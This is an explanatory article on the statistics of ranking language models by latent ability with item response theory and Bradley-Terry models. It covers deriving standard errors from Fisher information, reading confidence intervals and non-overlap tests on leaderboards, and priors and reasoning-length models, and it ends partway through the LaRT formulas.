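# Confidence intervals for the estimated abilities of language models, and when they show that one model is better than another

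## Ranking models by an ability that cannot be observed

Developers and researchers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, by asking them all the same questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of marking the answers, and a leaderboard is the resulting ranking. The simplest score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Many leaderboards instead show an estimate of θ, a number that represents how strong a model is. Statisticians call θ a latent ability because they cannot observe it and have to infer it from the model's answers, or from votes in which people choose between two models' answers.

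Any estimate of θ depends partly on which questions or voters were included by chance. Leaderboards therefore often show a confidence interval, a range that allows for this chance variation, as a bar around each estimate, and readers use the bars to judge whether a lead is real. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) call model evaluation "fundamentally comparative" because its main purpose is often to find out whether one model is better than others. They also complain that researchers often report differences in score without a significance test, and so mistake noise for progress.

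### From a table of answers to an ability

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per question. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents this table as a matrix R, where R<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if model i answers question j correctly and 0 if it does not. In the small invented table below, the questions run from easy to hard, and a dash means the model was not asked that question.

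| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| L | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 67% |

M ranks above L by percentage correct, even though L correctly answered every question that M did, plus one that M got wrong. M ranks higher only because it was not given the two hardest questions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, attribute this weakness to the fact that accuracy "treats all questions equally", whether nearly every model can answer them or only the best can.

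Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, used simulations, where the true ranking is known, to test how well average scores rank models. When 12 simulated models were all tested on the same eight tasks, the plain average recovered the true order perfectly. Another simulation covered eight security products and six types of attack, but a third of the combinations were missing and some products were tested mostly on easy attacks. The rank correlation between the averages and the truth fell to 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement), while estimated abilities still gave the right order. Kang generated the data from the same kind of statistical model that the ability estimates assume, which favors those estimates, but the average's failure does not depend on that choice.

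Gaps in the table are common. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, report that models with large thinking budgets sometimes run out of time and return nothing. GPT 5.4 had a raw mean of 0.620 at its "High" setting and 0.616 at "X-High", where it failed more often. When they treated the failures as missing answers, the order flipped, with an estimated ability of 1.21 at "High" and 1.23 at "X-High". Whether to treat a timed-out answer as missing or wrong depends on what the ability is supposed to mean. The new lead of 0.02 is small beside the typical interval on the same leaderboard, about 0.05 either way. Patel and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below roughly 0.1, so these estimates are too close to show which setting is stronger.

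If every model answers every question, ranking models by estimated ability gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares models' cultural knowledge across languages, the rank correlation between ability and accuracy within a single set of questions is 0.9999. On the GIM leaderboard, the ordinary correlation is about 0.99. Estimated abilities are still useful because they put results from question sets of unequal difficulty on a common scale, where 70% on a hard set indicates more ability than 70% on an easy one. Estimating abilities also provides a measure of uncertainty that gives more weight to the more informative questions.

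Takayama and Shimizu use "ability" to mean only performance on one benchmark, run in one way, and caution against taking it for general intelligence or reasoning competence.

### The formulas

Item response theory (IRT), which grew up around educational and psychological testing, connects the unseen ability to the visible answers. It calls each question an item. The simplest version is the Rasch model, in which an item has only a difficulty, b:

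$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers item } j \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. This difference is measured in logits and equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one logit higher, and 88% when it is two logits higher.

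Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, derives two consequences that matter for comparisons. First, dividing one model's odds of answering an item correctly by another model's odds on the same item cancels the item's difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference between their abilities. Abilities estimated on different items can therefore share a scale, provided the items' difficulties are known on that scale and the statistical model fits. Second, when all models face the same items, a model's number of correct answers contains all the information in the table about its ability, so knowing which items it got right adds nothing.

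Real items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad a_j > 0$$

The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. For a model one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 88% if a is 2 but only 62% if a is 0.5. The number of correct answers is no longer enough to estimate ability, because a correct answer to a highly discriminating item counts for more. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks and found that many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer labels. The fitted model gives such items little weight, which is a practical advantage over the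 percentage of correct answers.

Xu and colleagues use a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve σ by Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_j\theta_i + b_j)$$

The idea is the same, but the curve is slightly different. Here b measures easiness, so a smaller b means a harder item. The units also differ. Multiplying the input of the logistic curve by about 1.7 makes the two curves nearly coincide, so a gap of 1 on a probit scale corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 logits.

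Votes need no items at all. On the Arena platform, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes it, a user enters a prompt, sees the responses of two models and can pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such votes into abilities:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their abilities. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of the question. Other accounts, such as *DSArena* (2026), give each model a positive strength. The logarithm of that strength is θ.

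None of these formulas determines where zero lies on the ability scale. Adding 5 to every ability in a Bradley-Terry model, or to every ability and every difficulty in a Rasch model, leaves all the predicted chances the same. Analysts therefore adopt an identification constraint, a convention that fixes the scale. The ratings of the French arena Compar:IA in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) have a mean of 1000 only because of such a constraint. In the two-parameter model the unit is also a convention, since halving all abilities and difficulties and doubling all discriminations changes no prediction. Differences between abilities on one scale are therefore meaningful but ratios are not, so a model rated 1600 is not twice as strong as one rated 800.

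Bradley-Terry and IRT both assume that a single number can rank the models. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of Bradley-Terry abilities can reproduce the pattern. IRT has the same problem when a model excels at mathematics but fails at coding. The formulas also assume that a model's answers are independent of each other, given its ability and the difficulty of the questions. Several questions about the same reading passage can easily violate this assumption.

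### What a 95% interval promises

Suppose three models answer the same 200 questions, all equally difficult and equally discriminating. Model A gets 140 right, B 116 and C 110.

| Model | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 70% |
| B | 116 | 58% |
| C | 110 | 55% |

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. In GIM, the middle 90% of questions span almost 14 logits of difficulty. When the questions are all alike, a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability, but the score still depends partly on chance. On another 200 questions of the same kind, model A might have answered 133 or 146 correctly.

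The standard error measures that scatter. It is the estimated standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the data collection, and statisticians calculate it from the one set of answers they have. To do so, they must decide what counts as a repetition, because the scatter may differ between asking the model new questions and asking it the same questions again.

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and Patel and colleagues build theirs this way. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the errors of many estimates well when there are plenty of data. Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s with the guarantee that, over many valid applications, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*,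 stress that this guarantee concerns the long run. A particular interval for A's ability either contains the true ability or doesn't, and 95% is not the probability that it does. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which abilities were likely before anyone saw the answers.

If someone repeated the evaluation independently and with the same precision, the new estimate would fall inside the old 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the new estimate has its own error. The 95% coverage also holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation do. If the formula is wrong or the questions are not independent, the true coverage may be far from 95%, and readers cannot tell this from the error bar.

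People with statistical training get these points wrong too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. Other researchers have criticised the wording of that questionnaire, but later surveys in Spain and China also found high error rates.

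### Tests, and the question about the chart

A confidence interval describes one model's ability. To decide whether two models differ in ability, researchers use a hypothesis test, which is a rule for when to declare a difference, ideally fixed before anyone looks at the data. The null hypothesis here is that the two abilities are equal. The P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions are true. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if P is 0.05 or less.

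The size of such a rule is the chance that it declares a difference when there is none. A test at the 5% level should have a size of no more than 5%. The rule's power is the chance that it declares a difference when there is one, which depends on how large the true difference is and how many questions the models answered. With 200 questions, most tests would miss a true gap of three percentage points, the distance between the scores of B and C. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. Even if two independent studies each have 80% power to detect a real difference, Greenland and colleagues calculate that there is about a one in three chance that only one of them will find it.

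With enough questions, even a trivial advantage becomes statistically significant. In one of the studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that a statistically significant difference always matters to patients. Readers of a leaderboard can likewise assume that a "significantly better" model is better by enough to matter.

Suppose a chart of estimated abilities, much like the GIM leaderboard of Patel and colleagues, shows a 95% confidence interval for each model. Two of the intervals do not overlap, and the caption calls the higher model significantly better. Under what conditions is that true?

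The caption follows the non-overlap rule, under which one model is declared better when the lower end of its interval lies above the upper end of the other's. Because this rule sorts results into "difference" and "no difference", it is a hypothesis test with its own size and power. Neither can be read directly from the 95% confidence level of each bar, because that level applies to one model's ability and the caption compares two.

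## Deriving the standard error of a maximum-likelihood ability estimate

The non-overlap rule compares the ends of two bars, which depend on the standard error of each estimated ability. The usual formula for that standard error comes from mid-twentieth-century research on exams and mental tests. Lord (1951), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Test Scores*, proposed estimating an examinee's ability by Ronald Fisher's method of maximum likelihood, which chooses the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Lord (1953), in *An Application of Confidence Intervals and of Maximum Likelihood to the Estimation*, derived the standard error of that estimate and related it to how well the test separates strong examinees from weak ones. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, worked out much of the theory for the logistic curves that most language-model leaderboards of this kind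 now use.

The derivation treats the difficulty and discrimination of every question as known, so the only unknown is the ability of one model. In practice, analysts estimate these values too, which adds uncertainty that the formula below leaves out.

### The likelihood of one model's answers

Let R<sub>j</sub> be the model's answer to question j, again 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and let P<sub>j</sub>(θ) be the chance that a model of ability θ answers it correctly. If the answers are independent given the ability, the probability of the whole set of answers is a product, with a factor P<sub>j</sub> for each correct answer and 1 − P<sub>j</sub> for each wrong one. Independence here means that for a model of known ability, getting the first question right does not change the chance of getting the second one right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

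$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[R_j \log P_j(\theta) + (1-R_j)\log\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Model A answered 140 of its 200 questions correctly. If we set the zero of the ability scale at the questions' common difficulty, the log-likelihood of an ability θ is 140 log σ(θ) + 60 log(1 − σ(θ)). This is −138.6 at θ = 0, rises to a peak of −122.2 at θ = 0.847, and falls to −130.3 at θ = 1.5. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the ability at the peak, 0.847.

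At the peak the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. Statisticians call this slope the score function, a confusing name here because it is not the model's score on the benchmark. Differentiating the sum gives the score equation:

$$\ell'(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P_j'(\theta)}{P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)}\,\big(R_j - P_j(\theta)\big) = 0$$

Here P<sub>j</sub>′ is the rate at which the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Each question contributes the difference between the observed result and the formula's prediction, multiplied by a weight.

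In the Rasch model every weight is 1, so the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. For A, 200 σ(θ̂) = 140, so θ̂ = ln(140/60) ≈ 0.847.

In the two-parameter model the weight is the discrimination a<sub>j</sub>, so the estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the questions the language model got right. Birnbaum gives an extreme example with four questions, two with a discrimination of 100 and two with a discrimination of 1. The possible totals are 0, 1, 2, 100, 101, 102, 200, 201 and 202. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how many of the first two questions a language model gets right, and the other two only separate models that tie on those.

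The same weighting appears in Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. For many of the models, they replaced R<sub>j</sub> with the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. When they plotted each model's estimated ability in high school government and politics against its average probability, they found several curved bands, and the upper band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral's. When they weighted the average by discrimination, the bands nearly merged into a single curve. They point out that the score equation makes the bands merge, so the merging is not separate evidence that the differences between model families have disappeared.

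### From the slope to the standard error

This standard error measures how much the ability estimate would vary if the model repeatedly gave new answers to questions with the same difficulties and discriminations, answering question j correctly with probability P<sub>j</sub>.

Write θ for the true ability. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero at θ̂, and if θ̂ is close to θ, a straight line approximates the slope well between the two:

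$$0 = \ell'(\hat\theta) \approx \ell'(\theta) + (\hat\theta-\theta)\,\ell''(\theta) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta - \theta \approx \frac{\ell'(\theta)}{-\ell''(\theta)}$$

The error of the estimate is roughly the slope at the true ability divided by the curvature there. Sinharay (2026) derives this expression in *Simplicity Above Elegance* as a step towards correcting statistics that flag suspicious answer patterns in exams. For example, suppose A's true ability were 0.7. A model of that ability would answer 133.6 of the 200 questions correctly on average, and A answered 140, so the slope is 6.4. The curvature is 44.3, so the approximation puts the estimate 0.143 above the true ability. The actual estimate, 0.847, is 0.147 above it.

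Both parts of the fraction are sums over many questions, and a different theorem applies to each. The law of large numbers applies to the curvature. As the number of questions grows, the ratio of the curvature to its expected value approaches 1. That expected value is the Fisher information:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\big(P_j'(\theta)\big)^2}{P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big)}$$

At the true ability, R<sub>j</sub> equals P<sub>j</sub> on average, so each term of the slope has a mean of zero. The variance of a single answer is P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>). Multiplying it by the square of the question's weight gives (P<sub>j</sub>′)² divided by P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>), which is the question's term in the formula for I(θ). Because the answers are independent, the variances add up to I(θ). The slope is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem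 it is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance I(θ). Sinharay uses a version of the theorem that allows the terms to have different distributions, because the questions are not all alike.

Dividing a quantity with variance I(θ) by I(θ) leaves a variance of I(θ)/I(θ)², or 1/I(θ). Therefore, with many questions,

$$\hat\theta \;\approx\; \text{Normal}\!\left(\theta,\ \frac{1}{I(\theta)}\right), \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{I(\hat\theta)}}$$

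The true ability θ is unknown, so the standard error uses the information at the estimate θ̂. This works in large samples because θ̂ approaches θ and the information changes smoothly between them. The formula simplifies to 1/√I because I(θ) is both the variance of the slope and the expected curvature. These two are equal when the assumed formula for P<sub>j</sub> is right and the answers are independent. If either assumption fails, they can differ, and 1/√I may be the wrong standard error.

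### How much each question contributes

The Fisher information is a sum with one term per question, and its general formula reduces to a specific one for each statistical model introduced earlier.

| Statistical model | Chance of a correct answer, P<sub>j</sub> | Information, I(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | σ(θ − b<sub>j</sub>) | Σ P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>) |
| Two-parameter logistic | σ(a<sub>j</sub>(θ − b<sub>j</sub>)) | Σ a<sub>j</sub>² P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>) |
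| Probit | Φ(a<sub>j</sub>θ + b<sub>j</sub>) | Σ a<sub>j</sub>² φ<sub>j</sub>² / [Φ<sub>j</sub>(1 − Φ<sub>j</sub>)] |

In the probit row, φ is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution, and both φ<sub>j</sub> and Φ<sub>j</sub> are evaluated at a<sub>j</sub>θ + b<sub>j</sub>.

In all three models, a question is most informative when the language model has an even chance of answering it correctly. The general formula for the information divides the square of the slope P<sub>j</sub>′ by the noise P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>). The noise is largest at an even chance, but the chance of success also rises most steeply with ability there, and the slope has the greater effect because it is squared. In the Rasch model the slope equals P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>), so the information is also P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>). A language model that answers a question correctly 99% of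 the time would still do so about 97% of the time if its ability were one logit lower, so its answer provides little information about its ability.

The next table gives the information per question in the Rasch model and the number of questions needed to match the standard error of 0.154 from A's 200 questions.

| Chance of success | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 168 |
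| 70% | 0.21 | 200 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 467 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 885 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4,243 |

A benchmark that models have nearly mastered therefore needs many times more questions to measure their abilities equally well. The information in a question also depends on which model is tested. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model whose ability rose steadily across 50 checkpoints in its training, and calculated the information in each question of HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. The most informative questions were very easy ones early in training and very hard ones at the end. They then built a method that repeatedly asks the question with the most information at the current ability estimate. A measure of how erratically results jumped during training was 10.7 with this method, compared with 28.3 for an existing method that used 10 questions per benchmark. They attribute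 the steadier results to the choice of questions. The information formula is evidently good enough to guide that choice, although steadier results do not prove that the standard errors are accurate.

Because the formula squares discrimination, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides sixteen times as much information as one with a discrimination of 0.5 when the model has an even chance of answering each correctly (1 compared with 0.0625). The more discriminating question has this advantage only for models whose ability is near its difficulty. For a model three units above the difficulty of both questions, it provides only 0.010, because the model is almost certain to answer it correctly, while the less discriminating question still provides 0.037.

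Takayama and Shimizu found very large differences in discrimination between MMLU subjects. The mean was 1.93 in high school government and politics and 0.16 in high school mathematics, with each subject's scale set so that the reference models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. If two questions had these discriminations and a model had an even chance of answering each correctly, the politics question would be about 150 times as informative about the model's ability. The mathematics mean includes many questions with an estimated discrimination of zero, which contribute no information.

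Birnbaum derives information in another way, which also shows how much precision is lost by ignoring discrimination. Suppose we add up a model's answers, with any weighting, into a total that has expected value μ(θ) and standard deviation s(θ) at ability θ. To convert an interval for the total into an interval for ability, we divide by μ′(θ), the rate at which the expected total rises with ability, so the width of the ability interval is proportional to s(θ)/μ′(θ). Birnbaum defines the information in the total as (μ′(θ)/s(θ))². This equals the Fisher information when the answers are given the best weights, but it can be smaller for a plain count of correct answers. For example, suppose half the questions have a discrimination of 0.5 and half have 2, and the model has an even chance on all of them. The Fisher information averages 0.53 per question, but the information in the plain count averages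 only 0.39. Ranking by the count would therefore lose as much precision as throwing away about a quarter of the questions.

Multiple-choice questions need an adjustment, because even a very weak model sometimes picks the right option by luck. Birnbaum describes a model with a floor c, the chance of success for a model with no ability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta-b_j)\big)$$

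With four options and blind guessing, c is 0.25. Information then peaks where the chance of success is about 68%, and with a discrimination of 1 the peak is 0.155, compared with 0.25 when there is no guessing. The peak is lower because a correct answer may be a lucky guess, which makes it weaker evidence of ability.

### Observed and expected information

The Fisher information, or expected information, is the curvature of the log-likelihood averaged over all the answers a model of that ability might have given. The observed information, −ℓ″(θ̂), is the curvature for the answers the model did give. Analysts can use either to calculate a standard error, and Sinharay relies on the observed information approaching the expected information as the test gets longer.

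For the Rasch and two-parameter logistic models, the choice between observed and expected information makes no difference when the item parameters are known. The second derivative of the log-likelihood does not depend on the answers R<sub>j</sub>, so the two are equal at any given ability.

The observed and expected information can differ in the probit model. Suppose a language model answers 100 easy questions, with b = 1, and 100 hard ones, with b = −1, and all the discriminations are 1. If it gets 100 right in total, its estimated ability is 0, however the correct answers divide between easy and hard. The expected information at 0 is 87.7, which gives a standard error of 0.107. If the language model got 80 easy and 20 hard questions right, the observed information is 91.3 and the standard error is 0.105. If it got 90 easy and 10 hard questions right, the observed information is 82.7 and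 the standard error is 0.110. The probit model predicts a split of about 84 and 16. The observed information is higher than the expected information when the actual split is more even than that, and lower when it is less even. With 200 questions, the difference is too small to matter on most charts. It matters more when there are few questions or the answers fit the curve badly.

### The intervals for models A, B and C

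With the zero of the scale at the questions' common difficulty and the discrimination set to 1, the formulas reduce to something a reader can check on a calculator:

$$\hat\theta = \ln\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\text{correct}}+\frac{1}{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here n is the number of questions and p is the proportion the model answered correctly. For A the information is 200 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42, so the standard error is 1/√42 ≈ 0.154.

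| Model | Correct | Ability θ̂ | Information | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 0.847 | 42.0 | 0.154 | 0.545 to 1.150 |
| B | 116 | 0.323 | 48.7 | 0.143 | 0.042 to 0.604 |
| C | 110 | 0.201 | 49.5 | 0.142 | −0.078 to 0.479 |

The interval endpoints come from unrounded figures. On this scale, an ability of zero corresponds to a 50% chance of success on these questions, so C's interval including zero means only that C's chance of success could plausibly be 50%.

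A's ability estimate has the largest standard error of the three, although its accuracy has the smallest, at 3.2 percentage points against 3.5 for B and C. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the chance of success moves away from one half, so a percentage point of accuracy corresponds to more logits at A's level (0.048) than at C's (0.040). Multiplying A's 3.2 points by 0.048 gives 0.154 again. On a leaderboard of abilities, unlike one of percentages, the error bars should therefore widen for the strongest models if the questions are too easy for them.

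The logistic curve converts the ends of A's interval back into success rates of 63.3% and 75.9%. The usual interval, calculated directly from the percentage, is 63.6% to 76.4%. They differ slightly because the first assumes that the ability estimate is normally distributed and the second assumes that the estimated success rate is, and both assumptions are approximate.

A probit analysis of A's answers gives an ability of 0.524 and a standard error of 0.093. The standard error is smaller only because the probit unit is larger. The probit interval converts to success rates of 63.4% to 76.0%, almost the same as before. Birnbaum cites a proof that the logistic and probit curves always differ by less than 0.01 once their units are matched, so the choice between them seldom changes a conclusion.

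Suppose A had answered only 30 questions and got 21 right. Its success rate would still be 70% and its estimated ability 0.847. The information would be 30 × 0.21 = 6.3, so the standard error would be 0.40 and the 95% interval would run from 0.07 to 1.63. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions of the same kind.

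The shape of the log-likelihood also gives a rough check on the normal approximation. If the log-likelihood were a parabola, it would be 1.92 below its peak at both ends of a 95% interval. With 200 questions, it is 1.99 below at the lower end of A's interval and 1.84 below at the upper end, which is close. With 30 questions, it is 2.09 below at the lower end and 1.70 below at the upper end. The lower end of the shorter test's interval is therefore less compatible with the answers than the upper end, so a symmetric interval slightly misrepresents the uncertainty.

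### When the approximation holds

The result holds in the limit as the number of questions grows, so it requires an assumption about what kind of questions are added. Birnbaum suggests imagining that a test grows by adding complete sets of questions equivalent to the original ones. Sinharay makes a similar assumption, called lengthening by strictly parallel forms, and notes that the estimate then has the stated normal limit for most common IRT models. For a benchmark, this means adding questions with the same mix of difficulties and discriminations.

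Sinharay also ran a simulation. He generated 12 questions from the two-parameter model and repeated their parameters 5, 20 and 100 times to make tests of 60, 240 and 1,200 questions. Five simulated examinees, with true abilities from −2 to 2, each took every test 100,000 times. On the shorter tests, the average estimates were often visibly different from the true abilities, and the distribution of the estimates was far from normal. Both problems shrank as the tests got longer. The answers all came from the same statistical model that produced the estimates, so the simulation shows how long a test must be only for cases where that model is correct.

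Bias is part of the problem on short tests. Lord (1981) studied the bias of the maximum-likelihood estimate with known item parameters in *Unbiased Estimators of Ability Parameters, and of Their Parallel-Forms Reliability*. When all the questions are equally difficult, taking one more term of the expansion shows that the estimate is on average too far from the questions' difficulty, by about (2P − 1)/(2nP(1 − P)). For a model with A's success rate, this bias is 0.005 with 200 questions and 0.03 with 30. Both values are small compared with the standard errors of 0.154 and 0.40, and the bias shrinks faster than the standard error as questions are added.

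Independence can fail when questions share a passage or a prompt template. If the answers tend to be right or wrong together, the true scatter of θ̂ is larger than the formula gives, because the derivation adds only their separate variances. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests testing for this by subtracting the predicted chance of success from each answer's score and checking whether the residuals are correlated between pairs of questions.

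The total information must also keep growing as questions are added. A thousand extra questions that A would answer correctly 99.9% of the time have a total information of about 1, which is less than the information from five of its original questions. If each new question were easier than the last, the total could level off, and the normal approximation might never become accurate however long the benchmark was. Birnbaum rules this out by requiring each question's contribution to the variance to stay above some fixed minimum.

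Finally, the true ability must be an interior point of the scale, so that the log-likelihood can be expanded on both sides of it. A model that is certain to answer every question correctly has no finite ability in the Rasch model. The standard error grows as a model approaches that limit. With 190 of 200 correct, it is 0.32, twice A's. With 199 correct, it is 1.00, nearly all from the term for the single wrong answer. A perfect score has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, so analysts have to treat it separately.

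Lord (1983) and Klauer (1990) proved the normal approximation for questions marked right or wrong and a single ability. *The Asymptotic Distribution of Ability Estimates* (Sinharay, 2015) extends the proof to models with more than one ability and to tests that also include questions with several levels of credit, which matters for benchmarks that award partial marks. It also proves a similar result for the posterior mode, the most probable ability given a prior distribution and the answers.

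### Why more models do not help

In all of these results, the sample size for a model's ability estimate is the number of questions that model answered. When the item parameters are known, the log-likelihood for model A contains only A's answers, so adding other models to the leaderboard does not change the width of A's error bar.

When analysts estimate the item parameters from the same data, adding other models makes each ability estimate slightly more precise, because it makes the estimated difficulties and discriminations more precise. In simulations with 100 models, Takayama and Shimizu varied the number of questions from 25 to 1,000, and the standard errors of the abilities fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. They then kept 100 questions and the 100 original models, whose answers were marked right or wrong, and added up to 1,000 new models, for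 which they simulated probabilities of a correct answer, which are more precise than right-or-wrong marks. The item parameter estimates became much more precise, but the ability estimates of the original models improved only modestly.

The theory is harder when the abilities and difficulties are both unknown, because each new model or question adds another unknown to estimate. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves that the estimates are still approximately normal when the numbers of models and questions both go to infinity and stay within a constant factor of each other. The proof allows most of the answers to be missing. It does not cover cases where one number grows much faster than the other, as can happen when a few dozen language models answer many thousands of questions.

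## What a prior and the length of reasoning add to the interval

A maximum-likelihood estimate uses only the model's answers. Analysts often combine those answers with a prior distribution and report the posterior mode, the most probable ability given both. The center and width of the error bar then depend partly on the prior, although the bar looks the same on a chart.

The usual prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which adds −θ²/2 to the log-likelihood. At the new peak, the slope ℓ′(θ) equals θ instead of zero, so the estimate moves towards 0, which is called shrinkage. The prior also adds 1 to the curvature, so the approximate variance falls from 1/I(θ) to 1/(I(θ) + 1). The answers contribute I(θ) to the precision, which is the inverse of the variance, and the prior contributes 1.

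The next table applies this prior on the logistic scale used for models A, B and C. The questions all have a difficulty of zero on that scale, so a typical model under this prior would get half of them right.

| Correct answers | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Standard error | Posterior mode | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 (model A) | 0.847 | 0.154 | 0.828 | 0.152 |
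| 21 of 30 | 0.847 | 0.398 | 0.733 | 0.363 |
| 30 of 30 | none | none | 2.43 | 0.56 |

The prior hardly matters with 200 questions, but with 30 it moves the estimate by more than a quarter of a standard error. Analysts use a prior partly because it gives a finite estimate for a perfect score, although that estimate depends heavily on the prior.

When every model answers the same questions and has the same prior, shrinkage brings the estimates closer together without changing their order. A's lead over B falls from 0.524 to 0.511. The order can change when models have different priors, as happens when analysts use the length of a model's reasoning as evidence of its ability.

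### Posterior normality and repeated sampling

The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate measures how much the estimate would vary across repeated sets of answers. A posterior distribution instead assigns probabilities to the possible abilities, given the one set of answers observed. A range that contains 95% of this probability is a 95% credible interval.

For a long test, the two calculations give nearly the same numbers. Chang and Stout (1993), in *The Asymptotic Posterior Normality of the Latent Trait in an IRT Model*, proved that when there are many questions, the posterior distribution of ability is approximately normal, with its center close to the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ and its variance close to 1/I(θ̂). The proof assumes that the prior does not rule out the true ability, that the average information per question does not fall to zero as the test grows, and that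 any wrong ability fits the answers worse, on average, than the true one.

Kornely and Kateri (2022), in *Asymptotic Posterior Normality of Multivariate Latent Traits in an IRT Model*, extended the result to several abilities at once. They also proved that the posterior mode approaches the true ability as the number of questions grows. They call the resulting ranges "asymptotic credible intervals", a more accurate name than "confidence intervals".

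The prior's influence fades as the test gets longer, because its precision stays at 1 while the information from the answers grows. On a long test, a 95% credible interval therefore also contains a fixed true ability in about 95% of repetitions. On a short test, the 95% is an average over many models whose abilities follow the prior, and the rate for a particular model can be higher or lower.

Both proofs treat the item parameters as known. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Asymptotic Theory for Latent Variable Models*, dropped that assumption for the case where the numbers of test-takers and questions both grow. They proved that the posterior is approximately normal and, separately, that the posterior mode is approximately normal over repeated sampling. The second result justifies calling the interval a confidence interval, and it holds even if the true abilities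 do not follow the normal prior. Their conditions cover the logistic curve but not the probit curve, whose log-likelihood flattens too quickly at extreme abilities.

### A model of answers and reasoning length

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The Latency-Response Theory model (LaRT), developed by Xu and colleagues, uses the length of this reasoning as extra evidence of ability. They adapted the idea from educational testing, where researchers analyze both how long students take and whether they answer correctly.

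LaRT gives each language model an ability θ and a "speed" τ. A fast model is one that writes short chains of thought. If T<sub>j</sub> is the length of the reasoning on question j, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), the formulas are:

$$P(\text{correct on } j) = \Phi(a_j\theta + b_j)$$

$$\log T_j \sim \text{Normal}(\omega_j - \kappa_j\tau,\ \lambda_j)$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \tau\end{pmatrix} \sim \text{Normal}\left(\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

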